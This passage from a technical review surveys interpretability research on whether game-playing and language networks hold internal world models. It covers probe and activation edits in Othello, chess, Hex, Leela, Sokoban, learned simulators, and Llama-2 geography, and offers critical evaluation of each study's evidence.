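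Brodjian and colleagues think the rules of standard Othello are so complicated that few summaries simpler than the board would work. They suspect that in Rayworld, a coarser summary than the discs' positions and velocities is enough. To test this, they rendered each frame of the eight-ray world from a different viewpoint. The network had to process the current frame before it was given the next viewpoint, and then draw the next frame using only the activations it had already computed.

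| Viewpoint in the eight-ray world | Linear probe edit | Gradient edit |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | +0.21 | −0.07 |
| Changing, next frame drawn from stored activations only | +0.55 | +0.42 |
| Changing, next frame drawn from the full history | −0.79 | −0.61 |

Both edits now succeeded on continuous positions. With 128 rays the gain was smaller, from −0.02 to +0.20 for the linear edit.

I think the experiment is better evidence about the restriction on looking back than about the size of the summary. In another version of Rayworld, five observers around the arena watched at the same time and determined the positions far more precisely. Histories with different positions should then mostly lead to different futures, so even the smallest summary should be detailed, yet probe-based edits failed. Brodjian and colleagues reply that these five viewpoints were always known in advance. The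 adjacent game without flipping raises the same difficulty, because its legal moves depend on the colours. Causal states determine what information a network needs, but not where or in what format it keeps that information. A transformer can reread its whole input at every step, so it may never have to collect the state in one place.

The network also undoes edits when it rereads the unedited history. In standard Rayworld, a single edit with the inverse map had an index of +0.61 on the next frame but −0.63 one frame later. To make the change last, Brodjian and colleagues calculated where the moved disc would have been in each earlier frame and used the inverse map to have the network redraw the history. The edit then persisted as the network generated 15 more frames. This method requires a world whose motion can be run backwards, and every step depends on states supplied from outside. The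 edits in the main experiments test only the next prediction, not whether the network carries the new state forward by the right rules.

### Two sets of rules in one network

A network that learns several games could keep a separate board for each. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on 20 million games from each of two rule sets, pairing standard Othello with one of three variants. In the first, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line flip. In the second, trapped discs disappear and players may move next to their own discs. The third keeps the standard rules but scrambles the names of the squares.

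The networks represented the board in largely the same way. Probes trained on standard Othello could edit the board in games with other rules nearly as well as probes trained on those games. This held even for the game with disappearing discs, where the directions of the two sets of probes had a cosine similarity of only about 0.67. With scrambled names, the similarity was 0.03, no higher than chance. Rotating one set of directions to best match the other raised it to 0.98, compared with 0.68 when random directions were rotated the same way. Applying a single rotation to the activations for a standard game also let the network predict the corresponding moves under the scrambled names almost perfectly.

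The same moves can produce different boards under different rules. In a network trained on both standard Othello and a version with fewer flips, Chawla and colleagues found a small group of components in the fourth and fifth layers that indicates which game is in progress. They tested the network on openings legal in both games and measured the probability it gave to next moves legal in only one. Standard Othello's moves received 48 per cent of this probability. Editing the components towards standard Othello raised the share to 68 per cent, and editing them towards the other game reduced it to 1 per cent. The same kind of edit to a comparison component had no effect. The network thus uses a representation of which rules apply as well as one of the board, although the edit only selects between rules the network has already learned.

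The game with disappearing discs had a different result, because few of its games stay legal under standard Othello rules for long. Chawla and colleagues estimate that of 20 million random games, about 19,500 are still legal under both sets of rules after five moves, and only about 19 after ten. For longer sequences that are legal under both, the best prediction therefore comes from assuming standard Othello. On these sequences, probes in the fifth layer read the standard board with about 99 per cent accuracy, but the board under the other rules with only about 67 per cent. Editing the second layer towards the other game raised accuracy on that game's board to 77 per cent.

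The same network predicted ordinary games with disappearing discs almost perfectly. Its representation of the board in that game is accurate for typical positions but poor for legal positions that almost never occur in training, so it is not faithful in the sense used here. A test on randomly generated games would be very unlikely to reveal the problem.

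## Chess models trained on game transcripts

Most of the Othello evidence comes from networks trained on random games. The network that Li and colleagues trained on human games made far more illegal moves, but it had only about 133,000 games to learn from. Karvonen suspected that this was too few and turned to chess in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), because the website Lichess has a public database with far more games. He downloaded 16 million human games.

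### Reading the board and the players' skill

Karvonen trained two transformers, one with 8 layers and one with 16, on transcripts of these games. A transcript might begin "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the network predicts it one character at a time, without being given a board or the rules. 99.8 per cent of the larger network's moves were legal. In a sample of 100 of its games, every one differed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so the network was not replaying memorised games.

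Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, found that networks trained on game transcripts can learn to make legal moves. Their notation gives each move's starting square and then its ending square, so an experimenter can test the network without a probe. If a bishop stands on f1, the experimenter enters "f1" and checks where the network would move it. After training on 200,000 games, the predicted square was legal 97.7 per cent of the time. A version that had seen the letters for the pieces during training could also complete "N" with a knight's square, and did so correctly at least 99.6 per cent of the time. Toshniwal and colleagues tested only the network's outputs and did not examine its activations.

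Karvonen used a linear probe for each square to classify it as empty or as holding one of six kinds of piece belonging to either player, for 13 options in total. Following the Othello result, the probes labeled pieces "mine" or "yours" instead of white or black. Another probe was trained to classify the player with the white pieces as weak or strong, based on Elo ratings, which are higher for stronger players. Weak players had ratings below 1550 and strong players had ratings above 2050. The game records do not include these ratings.

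| Network | Squares read correctly (per cent) | Players classified correctly (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6 | 90.5 |
| 8 layers, trained | 99.1 | 88.6 |
| 16 layers, untrained | 74.7 | 69.3 |
| 8 layers, untrained | 75.0 | 70.2 |

The untrained networks score well on individual squares partly because at least half of the board is always empty. An accuracy of 99.6 per cent per square means an average of 0.26 wrong squares per board, so at least 74 per cent of boards must be entirely correct.

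Random games involve no player skill. In real games, skill is part of the situation behind the transcript, though not part of the board, and it helps predict the next move because weak players choose different moves from strong ones.

### Removing a piece and changing the level of play

To test whether the network uses the board, Karvonen looked for a piece it was about to move, such as a pawn on c2. He subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the activations in several layers, left the game transcript unchanged, and sampled five moves from the network. If the edit works, these moves should be legal on a board without the pawn. The table gives the share of legal moves over 5,000 positions.

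| Network | Legal on the real board (per cent) | Legal on the edited board (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| 16 layers, edit | 85.4 | 92.0 |
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8 | 41.0 |
| 8 layers, edit | 81.8 | 90.4 |

Most moves that are legal without the pawn are also legal with it, so an edit that merely stopped the network from moving the pawn would also score well. The increase from 40.5 to 92.0 per cent therefore does not by itself show that the network uses the board. The column for the real board is more informative. Only 85.4 per cent of the moves were legal on the real board, compared with 92.0 per cent on the edited one, so at least 6.6 per cent were legal only on the edited board. Nearly all of these must end on the emptied square or pass through it, like a queen's move from d3 to c2. The edit therefore also changed how the network moved its other pieces,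 which is good evidence that it uses the board. The method was not very precise, since eight per cent of the moves were still illegal and the probe's readings of the other pawns became less distinct.

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, got a similar result with a different network, trained on 94 million games in the notation that Toshniwal and colleagues used. The edit raised the share of probability that the network gave to continuations legal on the board without the piece from 41.0 to 88.8 per cent. As a control, they added random vectors of the same length. These left the network's first choice unchanged 98.75 per cent of the time, compared with 0.05 per cent for the probe's directions, so the size of the change to the activations does not by itself explain the effect.

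To represent the players' skill, Karvonen subtracted the network's average activations in 2,000 games by weak players from its average activations in 2,000 games by strong players. He then added the difference to the network's activations, or subtracted it, and had the network play against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting.

| Start of the game (16-layer network) | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
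|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |

The numbers are percentages of the possible points, with half a point for a draw. The drop after subtraction proves little by itself, because almost any damage to a network makes it play worse. More than 98 per cent of this network's moves remained legal, however. Play is less likely to improve by accident. Karvonen suggests that after random moves, the network continues the game as weak players would, and his skill probe classified 99.4 per cent of 4,000 such games as weak play. Bad moves in a strange position therefore don't prove that the network has lost track of the board. Illegal moves are stronger evidence that it has, because even weak players rarely make them.

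### Sound networks and adversarial games

A legal-move rate of 99.8 per cent is an average over ordinary games, and the last Othello network in the previous section failed on legal positions that ordinary games almost never reach. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, looked for such positions in chess. They call a network sound if its next move is legal after every valid game that is not yet over. If W(s) is the set of legal moves after the sequence s, and m(s) is the network's move, then

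m(s) ∈ W(s) for every valid s with W(s) ≠ ∅

Soundness depends only on the moves the network chooses, so a network that could find only one legal move in each position would still be sound. Soundness also doesn't require a world model, since a large enough table of games would pass the test. But a network that fails represents the board or the rules incorrectly, or does not apply them consistently.

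Nobody can check every possible game, so Balogh and Jelasity wrote an adversary, a program that plays white and tries to make the network break the rules. It considers each of its legal moves a and finds the illegal reply b to which the network would give the highest probability. It then plays

a* = the legal a with the largest value of max P(b | game so far, a), over all illegal b

Suppose white has three legal moves, and the most probable illegal replies to them have probabilities of 0.01, 0.20 and 0.04. The adversary plays the second of these moves because its illegal reply is the most probable. The network may well answer with a legal move that has a probability of 0.50, but the adversary repeats the procedure on every turn, and an illegal reply may eventually be the most probable one. The adversary plays only legal moves, so any illegal reply from the network is a counterexample to soundness.

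Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 12-layer networks, one for each combination of six game collections and four training methods. Each network played 1,000 games against the adversary, starting from the first ten moves of training games. None of the networks was sound, although those trained on large collections made legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 per cent of the time on ordinary test games.

The network trained on 10 million random games to predict the next token (a square, or the new piece when a pawn promotes) made legal moves 99.86 per cent of the time in test games, but the adversary succeeded in 97 per cent of games against it. These games lasted 52 moves on average after the opening, so the network made about 26 of them. If it made illegal moves at random at its usual rate, fewer than 4 per cent of such games would contain one.

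The network made an illegal move in 44.5 per cent of the games and wrongly predicted the end of the game in another 50.2 per cent. A false ending is also a mistake about chess, because every game in this collection ends by the rules, for example in checkmate. But the 97 per cent failure rate is about twice the rate of illegal moves.

The network trained in the same way on 16 million human games seemed much more robust, as the adversary succeeded in about 39 per cent of games. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that it only looked sound because it gives most of its probability to a few sensible moves, which lead the game back to familiar positions. So they replaced the usual openings with random legal moves. The adversary's success rate rose to 67 per cent after 20 random moves, 79 per cent after 40 and 86 per cent after 60. Even an opponent that moved at random now succeeded in 50 per cent of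 games, up from 11 per cent.

This is strong evidence that the network is not faithful, since the rules are the same in strange positions as in familiar ones. However, the 86 per cent may include cases where the network ended the game because it predicted a resignation. About 70 per cent of the human games end before the rules require it, usually because a player resigns after a blunder, and random moves produce many blunders. When the network chose the moves for both sides after a familiar opening, with any illegal white moves corrected, it wrongly ended 21 per cent of the games but made an illegal move in only 3 per cent.

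Many networks also broke down after move 150, the length of the longest training games. These networks use the GPT-2 design, which learns a separate vector for each place in the input, and the vectors for places beyond the longest training game are never trained. Even a network that tracked the board perfectly would have trouble there. This is a simpler explanation than that of Balogh and Jelasity, who take the breakdown as a sign that the networks have no abstract board that is independent of the length of the game. When they repeated the experiments with the LLaMA design, which encodes places differently, some networks kept making legal moves beyond that point. The adversary still beat the LLaMA network trained on 10 million random games 98 per cent of the time.

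### Three arguments that the networks do not use the decoded board

Balogh and Jelasity also trained linear probes to read the board from the last layer. They give three arguments that the decoded board has no causal role in the choice of moves in most of their networks. This conclusion seems to contradict the results of the edits by Karvonen and by Davis and colleagues.

They first built another adversary, which chooses moves that make the probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. If the network relied on the board state that the probe reads, this attack should cause many illegal moves. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, it succeeded 54 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for the original adversary and 67 per cent for random moves.

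The comparison with random moves is misleading because games against the random opponent lasted 107 moves on average, while games against the probe's adversary lasted 44. The network therefore had more than twice as many chances to fail against the random opponent, some of them past move 150. A breakdown by type of failure, which apparently leaves out the longest games, gives a different result.

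| Opponent | Illegal move (per cent of games) | False ending (per cent of games) | Average length in moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks the probe | 13.4 | 38.2 | 44 |
| Moves at random | 9.3 | 16.4 | 107 |

For this network, attacking the probe did cause failures. The argument is stronger for the network trained on human games, where the attack succeeded only about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for random moves. Even there, a few misread squares may not cause a failure, because the network needs only one legal move and most moves do not depend on most squares.

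For their second argument, Balogh and Jelasity used gradients to find the directions in the last layer's activations that most quickly increase the probe's error and the network's prediction error. The two directions were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity between 0 and 0.034 in all 24 networks. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the probe and the prediction rely on independent parts of the activations.

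But almost any two directions in a space with so many dimensions are nearly at right angles. For random directions in n dimensions, the cosine similarity has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of

1/√n = 1/√768 ≈ 0.036

We should therefore expect a small value unless there is a specific reason for the directions to align, which is doubtful here. A gradient points in the direction that corrects an error. In a random game, nobody can predict which legal move comes next, so most of the prediction error is unrelated to the board, and correcting it would not correct the probe's reading of a distant square. Still, the averages are larger than unrelated directions would give. Over 10,000 independent random pairs, the average should be within about 0.001 of zero, but it was 0.011 for the network trained on 10 million random games and 0.034 for the one trained on human games.

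The third argument concerns the illegal moves that the attack on the probe produced. If the network made these moves because it misread the board, they should be legal on the board that the probe decoded. Only 14 per cent of them were legal on that board for the network trained on 10 million random games, and 19 per cent for the network trained on human games. In the other cases, the decoded board was accurate enough to show that the move was illegal.

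This is good evidence that errors in the decoded board do not cause most of the illegal moves. The network may still use the board, because a player can see every piece correctly and still break a rule, for instance by moving a knight that shields the king from a rook. The most common failures fit this explanation, since networks often tried to move a piece that was blocked by another piece or could not move because the king was in check. Attempts to move a piece from an empty square would be clearer evidence that the network's board was wrong. The 14 per cent also needs to be compared with a control, the rate at which randomly chosen illegal moves would be legal on the probe's board.

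### Why the last layer is a poor place to look

All three arguments rely on a probe in the last layer, where the network may already have finished using the board. For example, one variant of the dial network computes whether the dial's position s is odd. Its first layer has the activations (s, 0). Its second layer keeps s and adds the answer q, which is 1 for odd positions and 0 for even ones, so its activations are (s, q). The network then outputs q.

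In the second layer, the only linear probe that reads every position exactly has weights (1, 0), while the output has weights (0, 1). These two weight vectors are at right angles, although the network computes its answer entirely from s. With the dial at position 1, the effect of an edit depends on the layer.

| Edit | Second layer | Probe reading | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
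| Change s to 2 in the first layer | 2, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Change s to 2 in the second layer | 2, 1 | 2 | 1 |

Transformers work in a similar way. Each layer adds its results to the vector it receives, so information can remain in the activations after the network has used it.

Karvonen's chess network behaves like this too. When he removed a piece from the 8-layer network by editing a single layer, the share of moves that were legal on the edited board was:

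| Layer edited | Legal moves (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 47.6 |
| 4 | 73.4 |
| 5 | 85.5 |
| 6 | 77.2 |
| 7 | 56.8 |
| 8 | 42.5 |

Without an edit the share was 41.0 per cent, so editing the last layer had almost no effect. Someone who tested only that layer would have concluded that the network doesn't use the board, even though an edit to the fifth layer works well. Edits to Othello networks also succeed mainly in the middle layers. Davis and colleagues studied a network with 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector, like those of Balogh and Jelasity, and found that probes read the board best around layers six to eight.

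Another result from Balogh and Jelasity fits this account. They trained some networks both to predict moves and to make the board readable by a linear probe in the last layer. On the 10 million random games, this raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5 to practically 100 per cent, but the original adversary still succeeded in 98 per cent of games. Making the board almost perfectly decodable at the end of the network did not help the network follow the rules, much as h₂ does not help the original dial network output its position.

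Their evidence therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that the networks probably make little use of a board representation in the last layer. The networks may well use one in the middle layers. Karvonen's edits do not prove that they do, because he edited other networks in ordinary positions, where nearly all their moves are legal anyway.

### An experiment that could decide

An obvious next step is to make Karvonen's edits at every layer of the networks that Balogh and Jelasity trained. The probes should classify pieces as "mine" and "yours", since Balogh and Jelasity used black and white, labels that worked badly for linear probes in Othello. It would also be better to remove a piece that blocks another than the piece the network is about to move. If an edit removes a pawn from in front of a rook, the rook's new moves should become more probable, an effect that merely discouraging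 pawn moves could not produce. Edits with random vectors of the same length would serve as a control.

Even if such edits failed in every layer, the method could still be at fault. Davis and colleagues found that edits based on sparse autoencoders hardly improved on making no edit, although edits based on ordinary probes worked well in the same network. Experimenters could instead copy activations from a second game whose position differs by a single piece. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) describes copying activations between nearly identical positions in a chess engine that receives the board as input. In a network trained on transcripts, the experimenter should copy only the part of the activations that the probe reads, because copying whole vectors would also transfer everything else that differs between the games, possibly including the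 next move.

The most informative positions are those where the adversary has just forced an illegal move. If the board in the middle layers is wrong there, the experimenter can write in the correct one. If the network then makes a legal move, it was using the board, and the wrong board caused the mistake. If the move stays illegal even though the same edits work in ordinary positions, or if the board was right to begin with, the fault lies in how the network applies the rules. Balogh and Jelasity would then be right that better board reading cannot make these networks sound, but the reason would be that the networks misapply the rules, not that they ignore the board.

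## Game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning

Most game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) get the position as input, whereas networks trained on game transcripts have to work it out from a list of moves. Decoding the present position from an agent's activations is therefore little evidence of a world model, because the activations could just be carrying over the input. Researchers can learn more by looking for things the input doesn't show directly, such as threats, the consequences of a move, or moves the agent will make later.

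### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who will win, with a tree search that explores possible continuations. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied the network without the search. They treated a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. Many of their concepts came from Stockfish 8, which scores features such as mobility and king safety using hand-written rules. They wrote another 116 themselves, including pins and forks.

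For each concept, they trained linear probes at all 20 layers and at many points during training, on up to 100,000 positions from human games. Each layer has 16,384 activations, so they added a penalty that sets most of a probe's weights to zero. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples and the score

s = 2 × accuracy − 1

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. As controls, they trained the same probes on the network's input, and trained others to predict random numbers instead of a concept.

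Probes can read some concepts, such as the number of pieces each player has, from the input alone. Other concepts became readable only in the trained network. One was whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move, which probes read more accurately in later layers. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network looks at least one move ahead. But a mate threat is also a property of the present position, so the network might recognise common mating patterns without representing the position after the move.

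Stockfish's overall score for a position was hard to decode early in training, but after 64,000 of the million training steps, a probe on the tenth layer explained more than 75 per cent of the score's variance. In the 12 positions where the probe's estimate most exceeded Stockfish's score in White's favour, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring rules do not need to account for such captures because its search plays exchanges out to the end. A probe's errors may therefore reflect a real difference between the network's assessment and the human concept.

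All of this evidence is correlational, and McGrath and colleagues point out that a probe might detect something that merely correlates with the concept. It is hard to rule this out by changing the board, because changing one concept can also change another. For example, if a queen shields its king from attack, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check. McGrath and colleagues did not try editing the activations instead.

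Their method also finds only concepts that people already have. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) searched AlphaZero's activations for new concepts, kept those that another AI agent could learn, and had four leading grandmasters study example positions. A concept that can be taught contains useful information about chess, but AlphaZero might not use it to choose its own moves.

### What a Hex program represents and what it plays

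In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of pieces. A "bridge" consists of two pieces that can be joined through either of two empty cells. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other. A "dead" cell can't affect the result, whoever fills it.

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, tested an AlphaZero-style agent on nine Hex patterns. They trained probes to detect each pattern, then repeated this on boards with the cells rearranged in a fixed way. The rearranged boards contain the same information but no meaningful Hex patterns. They also built boards on which the agent wins only if it uses a given pattern correctly.

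By the end of training, the agent could use all the patterns that help to connect pieces. However, it still made pointless moves in 25 per cent of the tests on patterns of cells it should leave empty, and probes detected these patterns less well than the connecting ones. The agent may still have recognised them, because a wasted move does no harm if the result stays the same.

The agent began to play the patterns correctly before probes could detect them well in its network. Lovering and colleagues attribute this to the search, which can find a winning reply by trying it out. The network then learns to imitate the moves the search selects. Correct play by the whole program is therefore not evidence that the network represents a concept. Lovering and colleagues also did not test whether the agent plays badly on the boards where its network fails to represent the pattern.

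### A later move in Leela's activations

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) combined probes with interventions to study the network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero with its search switched off. The network, a 15-layer transformer with a separate activation vector for each square of the board, had learned to imitate the search results of an earlier network.

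"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests Leela on positions in which the right move depends on later moves. It starts with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and keeps those in which Leela gives each of the player's moves in the best line a probability of at least 50 per cent, while a much weaker network gives none of them more than 10 per cent. The opponent's reply must also be fairly obvious, with a probability of at least 50 per cent even in the weaker network. About 22,500 puzzles remain.

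In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook's move is the third in this line. To predict where the third move ends, the probe compares the vector of each square y with the vector of the square where the first move ends, here g6:

score(y) = (U h_y)ᵀ (V h_g6) + c

Training sets the matrices U and V and the constant c, and the probe's prediction is the square with the highest score. The prediction was correct 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent on a network with random weights.

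To test whether Leela uses this information, Jenner and colleagues searched for a small change to each board, such as an extra pawn, that made Leela reject the best move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original board, replaced the vector of one square in one layer with its vector from the changed board, and measured the effect on the log odds of the best move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. Replacing the layer 10 vector of the square where the third move ends reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Excluding this square, the first move's destination and the changed square, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

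They also found an attention head that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Blocking this one connection reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of the puzzles. Blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads follow the moves of a particular type of piece. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could help work out what the rook does there. In 60 per cent of puzzles with longer lines, blocking information out of the third move's destination square in only the heads for the piece that moves there reduced the log odds by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other types of piece had little effect. This suggests that Leela uses the consequences of the later move as well as its location.

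The selection of puzzles limits how far the result generalizes. In 83 per cent of them, the opponent's reply ends on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally much weaker in the other puzzles.

### A plan or a learned pattern

A chess network might learn the rule "sacrifice the knight on g6 if a rook can reach h4". It would need information about h4 to choose the knight's move, so a probe could find h4, and damaging the vector for h4 would make the move less likely. But the network wouldn't have to work out the resulting position or compare it with alternatives. Jenner's interventions show that information about the third move affects the network's choice, but they don't fully rule out that the network is using a rule like this.

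A planner can combine the same steps into longer sequences of moves and compare different sequences. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* therefore extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. The attention head that passes information back from the third move also does so from the fifth in some puzzles. Probes could still predict the seventh move better than probes on a random network could, though not well.

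The same study examined 609 puzzles in which Leela was about equally likely to choose either of two good lines. Damaging the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the other more likely, as we would expect if the network compares them. However, the head's importance depended strongly on which moves ended on the same squares and on whether the line led to checkmate. This looks more like a collection of specialised mechanisms than a general procedure. The paper acknowledges that it can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching, and suggests testing the network on chess with slightly different rules.

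A network may represent the winning line without playing it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's output step to earlier layers to see which move each would produce. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an earlier layer produced the right move but the final output did not. Probes could still predict the third move in these puzzles with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles that Leela solved. Blocking the connection that Jenner and colleagues had found also still had an effect, lowering the right move's probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent in one puzzle. Leela thus used the information, but something else had more influence on the final choice.

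Sandmann and colleagues think this is a learned preference for safe play. When they edited a late layer to reduce the weight on the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. The edit may be less specific than this figure suggests, because 87.3 per cent of the puzzles involve a sacrifice, where bolder play should help anyway. In a broader set of puzzles, Leela with the same edit also solved 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved before.

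### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. It can't pull, so a bad push may make the level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent with no built-in planner or simulator. Its network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square, and updates these numbers three times before each move.

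For every square, probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. The labels came from recordings of complete episodes because the right answer depends on the agent's later behaviour. Linear probes given only the 32 numbers at one square did far better than probes given the visible board.

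These probes had only 160 weights, so they are unlikely to have computed the agent's future moves themselves. The decoded directions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

Bush and colleagues then made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave its network 15 extra updates. The probes predicted its later behaviour better and better over these updates. In individual examples, paths grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and the agent replaced a direct but blocked route with a longer one. We would expect this improvement if the network were searching, although some of it might come from information spreading gradually between neighbouring squares.

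To test whether the agent follows the decoded plan, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route. Without an edit, the agent took the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate movement direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random vectors of similar length.

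| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe (per cent) | Agent's route, random (per cent) | Box's route, probe (per cent) | Box's route, random (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The effects of the random edits varied greatly, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so some must also have diverted the agent quite often. The result is clearest for boxes in the third layer. The agent still had to finish the level, so the edits changed its route without destroying its ability to play.

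Bush and colleagues define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by their predicted consequences and acting on them. The edits are good evidence that the agent acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is mostly examples in which it abandons a bad route. A more direct test would be to edit a predicted consequence, for instance by making the network represent a box as stuck, and check whether the agent changes its plan.

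### Agents that must contain a model

For some agents, there is a mathematical argument that they must have learned how their world changes. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that accepts many different goals, each with up to n steps. Its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. When it has to choose between two goals, its choice reveals which one it is more likely to achieve. From enough such choices, an experimenter can estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

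√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and an optimal agent, the error is at most 0.1. With δ = 0.5, the limit rises to about 0.14.

The theorem doesn't cover the chess and Sokoban agents, which pursue a single fixed goal. Richens and colleagues also prove that the choices of an agent that considers only immediate outcomes may contain no information about these probabilities. Even where the theorem applies, it concerns information in the agent's choices and doesn't show where the network represents the rules or whether it uses them to plan.

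### Simulators that agents learn

Other agents contain a network trained explicitly to predict what happens next. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two such networks, IRIS and DIAMOND, on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. The table gives the R² of the best linear probes for Breakout.

| Probe trained on | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
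| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A probe can read the paddle and the score from the pixels, so decoding them from the simulators doesn't show what the simulators have learned. The ball's position is more informative, but the pixel probe did worse on it than guessing the average. This suggests overfitting, so the comparison may exaggerate what the simulators add. In IRIS, the part that compresses each image already reached 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer that predicts the future raised this only to 0.85.

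Zhang also moved IRIS's activations along the probes' directions in Breakout. Larger edits changed the predictions more, with a correlation of about 0.97, and Zhang concludes that the network uses these representations. However, larger edits would probably change the predictions more in almost any direction. The study reports no comparison with random directions and does not check whether the ball or paddle moves to the intended place in the predicted image. In the world of moving discs, an edit could give exactly the intended probe reading without moving the disc, so the Breakout result does not show whether IRIS uses the decoded positions.

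Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested the rules more directly. They studied the simulators DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on three simple control tasks, such as swinging up a pole attached to a cart. If z is the simulator's internal state, a the action and f̂ its prediction rule, they call the simulator faithful when

f̂(zₜ, aₜ) = zₜ₊₁,  and z = z′ only if s = s′

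The prediction must match the internal state that the simulator computes after the real action, and different states of the world must have different internal states. A simulator of the moving dial that represents only whether the dial's position is even or odd would meet the first condition but not the second.

To measure the first condition, they let each simulator predict several steps ahead without new observations and calculated the R² between the predicted and actual internal states. For the second, they used nonlinear probes. Positions were mostly easy to decode, with errors of 0 to 7 per cent of those in a control with shuffled labels. Velocity errors were 3 to 22 per cent of the control's, and were larger for simulators trained on images than for those given the physical state directly.

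Agents could do well even when their simulators predicted badly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that had learned to choose actions and estimate rewards, and planned with the simulator alone. Performance dropped sharply on the pendulum and cart tasks when the inputs were images. The removed parts had evidently been compensating for the simulator's errors.

They also trained versions that received the correct velocities along with the images. For TD-MPC2 on the cart task, the R² ten steps ahead rose from 0.30 to 0.81, but the reward changed little. This shows that missing velocities were part of the problem. It doesn't show how the original simulator used the positions it represented, because the intervention changed what the network learned from rather than the activations of a trained network. The tests used random actions to cover many states, some of which a skilled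 agent may rarely visit. Errors in those states might not hurt the agent's performance, but a faithful simulator would have to predict those states accurately too.

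## Places on the map in language models

Unlike a chess engine, which receives the board as input, a language model receives only the name of a place. Anything its activations contain about where Lyon is must come from its training text. Researchers can look up the true position, so geography is a convenient test of whether a network can learn a map from text alone.

### Latitude and longitude in Llama-2

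Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, studied Llama-2, a family of language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They compiled separate lists of 39,585 places around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City, ranging from lakes and counties to schools. They ran each name through the model and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations at the end of the name. They also tried nonlinear probes with a hidden layer of 256 units. The table gives the R² on new places.

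| Places | 7 billion parameters, linear | 70 billion, linear | 70 billion, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| United States | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe hardly improved its accuracy, so the location information is available in a linear format. Accuracy rose through the first half of the model's layers and then levelled off. Asking the model for the location before giving the name made little difference.

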